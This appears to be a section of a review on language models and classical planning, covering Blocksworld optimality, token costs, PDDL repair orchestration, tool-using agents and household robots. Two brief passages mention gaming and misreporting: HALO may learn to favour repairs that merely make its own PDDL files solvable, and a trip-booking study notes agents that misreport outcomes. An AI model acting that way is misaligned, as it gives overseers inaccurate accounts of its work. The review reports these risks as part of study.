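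### How often models find a shortest plan

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) generated Blocksworld tasks whose shortest plans they could calculate. In most tasks, each tower contained at most one goal block, and the model had to stack the goal blocks on each other. The shortest plan for these tasks takes two actions for every block covering a goal block, plus two for every goal block after the first.

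They tested Gemini 3 Pro, and gave LAMA 60 seconds per task:

| What made the tasks harder | Tasks | Gemini: valid | Gemini: shortest | LAMA: valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taller towers, more towers and more goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| More towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Taller towers only | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| More towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

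Gemini solved 61 of 174 tasks and found a shortest plan for 43 of them. In the last set, its plans that were not shortest typically had 25% to 35% more actions than necessary. A* search with a standard admissible heuristic solved almost no tasks in the time allowed.

These tasks suit a model that knows how Blocksworld works. It can solve most of them optimally by clearing the goal blocks and stacking them in order, and a short program could do the same. LAMA lacks that knowledge, and the tallest towers contain nearly 12,000 blocks in total, which gives more than 140 million possible stacking actions. It probably ran out of time before its search had properly begun.

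The study also weakens the recall explanation. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the tasks as changes to an abstract graph, without mentioning blocks or towers. In the three sets they tested this way, Gemini still found 33 shortest plans, compared with 38 under the original wording.

Models get good results in Blocksworld but do not find short plans in every domain. In the sliding-puzzle study, even the best model's plans averaged about eight extra moves.

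### The cost of writing the description

Laule and colleagues' token counts allow a rough comparison of costs. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. Pereira and colleagues, for example, paid $20 per million for GPT-5.6 Sol's output and $4 for new input. The table applies this ratio of five to one to Laule and colleagues' 106 test problems, with the cost of asking DeepSeek v4 Flash directly for a plan set to 1:

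| Method | Relative cost per problem | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 1.0 | 79 |
| Direct answer with self-checking | 3.2 | 74 |
| PDDLCoder, file tools only | 3.5 | 68 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan critic | 3.8 | 73 |
| PDDLCoder with its steps in a fixed order | 8.2 | 60 |
| PDDLCoder | 8.5 | 95 |
| NL2Plan | 9.4 | 48 |
| VML-PDDL | 17.7 | 37 |

For a single problem, only the full PDDLCoder system gives a better result than a direct answer in return for the higher cost.

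### The cost of running the planner

Satisficing planners often find a plan within seconds and use far less energy than language models. Optimal search takes longer and often fails, but running it for five minutes still costs very little. The bigger drawbacks are the delay and the risk of ending up without a plan.

Pereira and colleagues spent an average of $17.30 and 70 minutes per domain having a model write a heuristic, after which the planner needed no further model calls. LeanPlan solved more of the competition tasks in ten seconds per task than Scorpion did in five minutes.

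### The cost of repair rounds

Agents that revise their work send much of the earlier conversation back to the model at each step, so input tokens add up. In the LeanPlan experiments, the agent averaged 33.7 million input tokens per domain and only about 103,000 output tokens. About 98.6% of the input was cached, so the provider had already processed it and charged a tenth of the usual price.

Each of the 22 extra problems that PDDLCoder solved with its critic cost about as much as 23 direct answers. Running the steps in a fixed order saved input tokens, but the model had to rewrite whole files instead of making small edits, so the total cost hardly changed.

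### The cost of human review

A person's time can easily cost more than all the tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, a direct answer as long as those in Laule and colleagues' study would cost about 16 cents. An hour of review at $60 would cost as much as about 380 such answers.

That comparison leaves out the work of checking the plans. Without a formal description or a simulator, someone has to check every plan or risk using a bad one. Once a person has reviewed a domain file, VAL can check every later plan against it with almost no extra effort.

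### When does a description pay for itself?

With output tokens at five times the price of input tokens, PDDLCoder's average run costs as much as 337,024 input tokens, and a direct answer costs as much as 39,524:

```
PDDLCoder:      172,979 + 5 × 32,809 = 337,024
direct answer:    2,474 + 5 ×  7,410 =  39,524
ratio:          337,024 / 39,524     ≈ 8.5
```

A description therefore has to serve at least nine tasks before it becomes cheaper than asking for nine plans. This assumes that:

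- the domain file is correct and works for all nine tasks
- each new problem file is free
- planner time and human review are free
- both methods are equally likely to succeed

The second assumption matters most. If a language model has to translate each new task, and each translation uses a fraction x of the tokens in a direct answer, the description saves tokens overall only after more than (8.5 − x) / (1 − x) tasks. If a translation uses half as many tokens as a direct answer, the break-even point rises from nine tasks to 17. If it uses just as many, the description never saves tokens. Problem files can take almost no tokens to produce when the facts are already in a database, as they might be for a warehouse or a delivery company.

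PDDLCoder solved more problems, so its cost per solved problem was only about 7.1 times as high. If the provider had cached all of PDDLCoder's input and charged a tenth of the usual price for it, the original cost ratio would have fallen to about 4.6.

The first assumption is also doubtful. For example, the false rule in PDDLCoder's Ring and Peg file could make other problems unsolvable if the file were reused.

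### A cheaper way to choose repairs

Some systems have many specialised repair routines, such as one for syntax errors and another for missing starting facts. A language model, called the orchestrator, decides which to run next. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) replaced this model with a much smaller one that runs on a single consumer graphics card. They call the system HALO.

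They first had GPT-5-mini choose the repairs, and kept only the runs that ended with a plan VAL accepted. They then created variations of these runs, filtered them again, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting 12,000 to 15,000 examples, each pairing a situation with the routine chosen for it. The model outputs a single token, the number of one of 21 routines. Fixed rules handle about a third of the decisions, such as calling the syntax routine for a syntax error.

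| | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | HALO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on PlanBench | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Success on trips, meetings and calendars | 51.5% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Success on other classical problems | 93.0% | 93.0% (subset only) | 95.8% |
| Cost of choosing repairs, per task | $0.18–0.22 | $0.06–0.08 | $0.004 |

The last row covers only the cost of choosing a repair routine. Most of the routines also call a language model, which costs extra, though HALO needed fewer calls overall. HALO's $0.004 does not include training.

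Mangannavar and colleagues count a plan as successful if VAL accepts it under the system's own PDDL files, so some of these plans may solve the wrong task. They used the same test to choose the training examples, so HALO may have learned to prefer repairs that make a problem solvable over repairs that make it accurate.

### Using a model to guide or divide the search

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Inspire or Predict?*, break a task into smaller goals and have Fast Downward solve them in turn. The order of the goals matters, so in the three-block problem their program would detect a conflict and move C off A before working on "B on C".

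If a smaller goal is still too hard, DeepSeek-R1 helps in one of two ways. It either picks the next action from a list of possible ones, or suggests an intermediate state for the planner to reach. The table shows how many tasks each method solved when the planner had three minutes, not counting the time for model calls:

| Method | Blocks (50) | Logistics (42) | Depot (22) | Mystery, with random names (30) |
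| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast Downward on the whole task | 26 | 17 | 5 | 15 |
| Smaller goals, no language model | 40 | 42 | 15 | 15 |
| Model picks actions | 37 | 42 | 17 | 15 |
| Model suggests intermediate states | 49 | 42 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5 alone | 50 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

Most of the gain came from dividing the task, which needed no language model. The intermediate states helped with another 13 tasks, while picking actions made no overall difference. The comparison favours the divided search because Yu and colleagues set Fast Downward to find an optimal plan for the whole task, while the other methods only had to find a valid one. Joining the shortest plans for smaller goals does not generally give a shortest plan for the whole task. In Logistics, the divided searches produced longer plans than DeepSeek-R1 did when it succeeded alone.

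An earlier study, *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also found that models were poor guides for individual steps. It considered tasks such as robot planning, where simulating each action takes a lot of computation. One test allowed 20 simulated actions for each of 600 Blocksworld problems. A model that chose one action at a time solved 52%, while a model that wrote a whole plan, received the simulator's error report and wrote a new plan solved 78%. In Logistics, the second method solved 82% of the problems, while a search that used the model to propose actions and rate states solved 4%. A model that writes whole plans can abandon a bad route all at once, but one that rates states can only choose among the options the search generates.

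### What changes when models get cheaper

If all token prices fall by the same factor, the break-even point stays at nine tasks because both methods use the same model, but the dollar difference between them shrinks. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, a PDDLCoder run of average length would cost about $1.35, so using one description for 100 tasks would save about $14.50 compared with direct answers. After a tenfold price cut, the saving would be $1.45, while an hour of human review would still cost $60.

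Cheaper models therefore weaken the case for writing descriptions by hand to save money, especially for small tasks where a bad plan does little harm. They also make it more attractive to have models write reusable descriptions and heuristics, since a tenfold price cut would lower the cost of a LeanPlan heuristic from $17.30 to $1.73. A user who needs proof that a plan is the shortest still needs optimal search, even if direct answers get cheaper.

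## Whether the approach works for agents that use tools

In puzzles and planning competitions, the planner is given every object and fact before the first action, which is not the case in most practical work. An agent that uses tools is a language model that can call other software, such as a flight search or a payment app, and it gets much of the information it needs from the replies. The agent can't determine these replies in advance. They can introduce new objects, such as an order number, partway through the task, and they reveal only part of the state.

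### Why standard PDDL does not fit

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay all of their friends $10 through an app. A direct translation into PDDL might look like this:

```
(:objects pay-app - app)
(:init (logged-in pay-app))
(:goal (forall (?f - friend) (paid ?f)))
```

If the goal is to pay every friend but the agent has not yet looked up who the friends are, the list of objects contains no friends. The goal is then already true, so the planner returns a plan with no actions, and VAL would accept it. Missing facts can also prevent the planner from finding a plan, because PDDL treats them as false. This happens if a payment requires enough money in the account and the agent has not checked the balance.

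The agent could look up the friends first and then write the problem file. This works when the necessary lookups are obvious, but in a longer task, choosing and ordering the lookups is a large part of the planning. Some planners handle uncertain situations, but Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* that these need complete models written by hand. Nobody could write such a model here, because it would have to include every list of friends that an app might return.

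### Planning with kinds of information instead of values

The method in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, or CGAP, leaves the unknown values out of the plan. In its main example, a user wants the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The agent has three tools. Fixed rules, with no language model involved, turn each tool's inputs into preconditions and its outputs into effects:

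| Tool | Preconditions | Adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lookup_city | a city name is available | coordinates are available |
| resolve_date | a day is available | a calendar date is available |
| forecast | coordinates and a date are available | the requested forecast is complete |

The state records that coordinates are available, but not which city they belong to. Tool catalogues always list a tool's inputs but often omit its outputs. When the outputs are missing, the rules fill in likely ones from the tool's documentation, or from its name if the name starts with a word such as "find" or "lookup".

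The agent then handles the request in five steps:

1. A language model lists the requested results, which here are three forecasts, and links each to the user's own words. It does not list the steps needed to get them. Each forecast becomes a separate goal.
2. A breadth-first search finds a shortest plan, which has one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts.
3. A language model works through the plan one call at a time. It never writes an input value itself. It points to a source, such as a phrase in the user's message or a field in an earlier reply, and a program copies or converts the value.
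4. Before each call, another program, the runtime, checks the preconditions, the sources and the format. If no source holds the value that a call needs, the model can propose up to four supporting calls. The runtime accepts them if the rest of the plan still works.
5. After each forecast, fixed checks and a separate model call decide whether the result matches the request. The goal counts as complete only if both accept it.

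The five planned actions become seven calls:

| Call | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| lookup_city: Paris | plan |
| resolve_date: next Monday | plan |
| forecast: Paris, Monday | plan |
| lookup_city: Nice | added by the model |
| forecast: Nice, Monday | plan |
| resolve_date: Tuesday | added by the model |
| forecast: Nice, Tuesday | plan |

After the Paris forecast, the state still shows coordinates as available, but they are wrong for Nice. The planner tracks only whether a kind of information exists, so the model still has to track which city or day each value belongs to.

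### What the runtime guarantees

Whatever the model proposes, every call's preconditions hold in the recorded state, and every input comes from a cited source or a default set by the application. If the search explores every reachable state and finds no plan, then under the fixed rules' description of the tools, no series of calls that the runtime allows can complete the request. If the search stops at its limit of 2,048 states, a plan may still exist. About 11% of turns ended in one of these two ways, and the researchers did not measure how often the search had explored every reachable state.

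A value can have a source and still be wrong. If the model cites the Paris coordinates when requesting the Nice forecast, the call passes every check made beforehand, and only the later review can catch the mistake. With a forecast, the mistake wastes one call, but with a payment, the money has gone to the wrong person before the review takes place.

CGAP also handles an unknown number of goals much less well than unknown values. For example, it has no clear way to pay "all" friends, because it fixes the list of requested results before the first call, when the number of friends is still unknown. After that, the model can add only supporting calls, so the user might have to send a second message once the agent has the names.

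### Results on four benchmarks

The researchers compared CGAP with a plain agent, which gets the same tools and calls them in a loop until it replies. For ToolSandbox, the table shows an average score out of 100, and for the other benchmarks the percentage of tasks solved in at least two of three runs. The first figure in each pair is the plain agent's:

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini |
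| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToolSandbox (phone settings, messages, reminders) | 52.3 → 81.2 | 58.6 → 83.1 | 72.4 → 86.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench (travel searches) | 47.6 → 58.0 | 53.2 → 64.0 | 60.8 → 66.0 |
| BFCL multi-turn (tool calls over a conversation) | 34.0 → 52.0 | 48.0 → 62.0 | 56.5 → 62.5 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service for a shop) | 47.4 → 61.4 | 33.3 → 44.7 | 64.9 → 73.7 |

The largest gain was 28.9 points. With gpt-oss-20b, CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent, but the extra tokens do not explain the gain. A plain agent that used about as many tokens to check its own work improved by at most 6.1 points. The researchers did not measure how much slower CGAP was.

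One experiment measured the planner's contribution by having a language model write the plans instead, with everything else unchanged. This lowered scores by 4.4 to 16.8 points with gpt-oss-20b and by at most 4.8 points with GPT-5 mini, for which only the ToolSandbox difference was clearly more than chance. Part of the drop came from a strict rule that ended a turn if the model's plan was still invalid after one correction. But the planner also led by 9.8 points on tasks where the model had never written an invalid plan.

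The planner helped most in a ToolSandbox category where a tool works only in certain states. For example, sending a message requires cellular service, and the agent can't turn that on while the phone is in low-battery mode. The researchers wrote these rules by hand. They also gave them to a plain agent, as sentences in its prompt, to see whether knowing the rules was enough:

| Version, all with gpt-oss-20b | Score |
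| --- | --- |
| Plain agent | 62.8 |
| CGAP with a model as the planner | 70.7 |
| Plain agent with the rules in its prompt | 79.6 |
| CGAP with a planner that ignores deleted facts | 89.5 |
| Full CGAP | 98.4 |

An agent that knew the rules closed a little under half of the gap between the plain agent and full CGAP. The fourth version only traces which tool supplies which input, so it can miss that one call disables something a later call needs. On the other three benchmarks, where the planning model contains no such effects, this simpler planner came within two points of the full search. Much everyday tool use apparently requires little more than calling the tools in the right order.

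The gains over the plain agent were smallest with GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three models, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Someone needs to repeat the test with models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 before concluding that a planner still helps them.

### How much of an agent's performance comes from the model?

A *harness* is the program around a language model that decides what the model sees at each step. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, built one in layers to measure what each layer contributed. The task was a version of the game Battleship with hidden ships on an 8-by-8 board. The player has 40 shots to hit 14 ship squares, can ask up to 15 questions, and sometimes receives false information. Each version played 54 games:

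| Player | Turns that used a language model | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness that estimates where the ships are | 0% | 27 |
| The same, plus planning one step ahead and asking questions | 0% | 40 |
| The same, plus fixed rules for changing tactics | 0% | 30 |
| The same, plus a small model that can change tactics | 4.3% | 29 |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 100% | 16 |
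| GPT-5 mini alone | 100% | 42 |

The planning layer, which does not call a model, raised the number of wins from 27 to 40, and Jung and Son conclude that most of the agent's performance comes from the harness. They describe the confidence intervals for the two results as separate. The intervals overlap slightly, but the gain is still unlikely to be luck. Some of it may come from asking questions, which the simplest version could not do. The planning layer compares possible next moves and does not run a classical planner.

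The 4.3% figure is weak evidence of what a model could contribute, because the harness called its model only after a run of low confidence, and that model was small enough to run locally. GPT-5 mini played without this support and won two more games than the best harness. In Battleship, a programmer can write code that estimates where the ships are, so a harness can replace the model. But for most tool tasks, such as handling a customer's complaint, nobody knows how to write the equivalent code.

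### When part of the state is hidden

Huang and colleagues tested whether formal descriptions help when the agent has to explore. In their household task, an agent moves an object between two of five rooms, which have 15 places where objects can be. The agent starts without knowing where anything is or how the rooms connect. A model either wrote the plan directly or wrote PDDL for a classical planner.

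Each method had two versions. The cautious version planned only as far as the known facts allowed and then looked again. The bold version filled the gaps with guesses and planned all the way to the goal. The table shows the results for 100 tasks, with failed attempts and model calls averaged per task:

| Method | DeepSeek-Flash: solved | Failed attempts | Model calls | Qwen3.8-27B: solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
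| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, bold | 98 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 100 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Direct, cautious | 100 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 100 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| PDDL, bold | 75 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 26 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| PDDL, cautious | 63 | 11.6 | 24.4 | 30 | 5.3 | 18.3 |

Direct planning did much better, but the models using PDDL had to write the action rules as well as the facts, so the result partly reflects how often models get such rules wrong. In a simpler task, models had to find a coin in a nine-room building using only two kinds of action. When the connections between the rooms were hidden, DeepSeek-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash solved at least 96% of the problems with PDDL, and Qwen solved about 75%.

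The formal approach also produced state-tracking errors in the coin task. With a complete map but only one attempt, DeepSeek-Flash's cautious PDDL version failed on 31 of 100 problems. In 30 of those failures, the problem file put the agent in the wrong room, usually because the model had copied the starting room instead of updating it. A planner tracks the state within a single plan, but in this system the model had to carry the state over from one plan to the next. CGAP avoids this error by having a program update the state after every call.

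Standard PDDL also can't express that something is probably true. When the researchers told the models, for instance, that room 2 was east of room 1 in 86% of buildings, the bold PDDL versions often recorded such connections as facts. Guessing with these statistics took about 40% fewer model calls than planning cautiously, but the study tested only accurate statistics. Huang and colleagues recommend guessing only when failures are easy to fix. An agent can easily leave a web page it opened by mistake, but an error in a laboratory procedure may be permanent.

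### Household robots

A robot has to recognise the objects around it before it can plan. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that handles recognition and planning separately. First, a model that can read images chooses where to look in a simulated home, while a program records the objects and positions that the evidence supports. Then a language model writes a plan from that record. A second program tracks the state and blocks any word that would lead to an impossible action. A tree search compares possible continuations, using standard planning heuristics to estimate how close each one is to the goal.

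They tested it on 200 tasks in the simulator VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld. The direct models chose one action at a time from the camera image:

| Method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system, Qwen3.5-4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Full system, Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, direct | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, direct | 91.0% | 50.8% |

In ALFWorld, the larger Qwen model solved 32.3% of the tasks with impossible actions blocked but no search, 29.2% with search alone, and 95.5% with both. As in the 8-puzzle, ruling out illegal moves was not enough to find the way to the goal.

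Most of the remaining failures came from misreading the images. In one typical case, the model missed a fork that blended into a tabletop, so the fork was missing from the planner's input. The system also read its goals from the benchmark's formal annotations, while a home robot would have to work them out from a spoken request.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEX*, start from written descriptions instead of images. A small model, Qwen3-8B, only fills in a form with the objects, their relations and the goal. A script turns the form into a problem file, so the syntax is always correct, and Fast Downward looks for a plan. If this fails, GPT-4o reads the error report and repairs the file. It might add, for example, that a running microwave must be closed. The table shows average success on eight competition domains and four kinds of household task:

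| Method | Competition domains | Household tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 11.9% | 27.2% |
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 71.9% | 20.0% |
| DUPLEX without repairs | 83.8% | 50.9% |
| DUPLEX with repairs | 97.5% | 83.5% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the first row is weak evidence about current models. The repair step starts only when planning fails, so it does not catch files that can be solved but describe the wrong task. Hua and colleagues list the handwritten domain files as a limitation and warn that repairs may be too slow for real-time control. They did not test a physical robot.

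Both robot systems started with ready-made action rules, while the models in Huang and colleagues' study had to write their own. This probably explains much of why formal planning helped the robots but did so badly in the text-based household task. Neither robot study includes the strongest rival approach, in which a coding agent writes the robot's program in advance.

### Little evidence from systems in use

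None of these studies reports results from a system in everyday use. The closest is a June 2026 demonstration by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues at Colorado State University and J.P. Morgan. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* uses a PDDL planner to direct language-model agents that book trips. The planner determines that the trip needs a flight and a hotel, and an agent picks the actual flight.

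The planner can't predict exactly what each action will do, and it depends on agents that can misreport what happened. If a booking fails, the system tries again. If it succeeds but conflicts with the schedule, an agent corrects the PDDL state and the planner makes a new plan. That correction can also be wrong, and then the new plan starts from a false state. Daneshi and colleagues suggest looking for plans that still reach the goal when a few failures go unnoticed, but they leave open how to find such plans.

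Tools in real use also break, change or disappear. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks with very large sets of tools. GPT-5.4 got 51.9% of tasks right when every tool worked, but only 11.4% under the most severe disruption, when tools could be missing, faulty or misleading. Invalid calls did not fully explain the differences between models, because agents also explored their options badly. A planner that guarantees valid calls would therefore prevent only some of the failures.

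CGAP plans again after a failed call, which should help. With gpt-oss-20b, it succeeded in 52% of 50 test conversations that withheld a necessary tool, compared with 36% for the plain agent, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.
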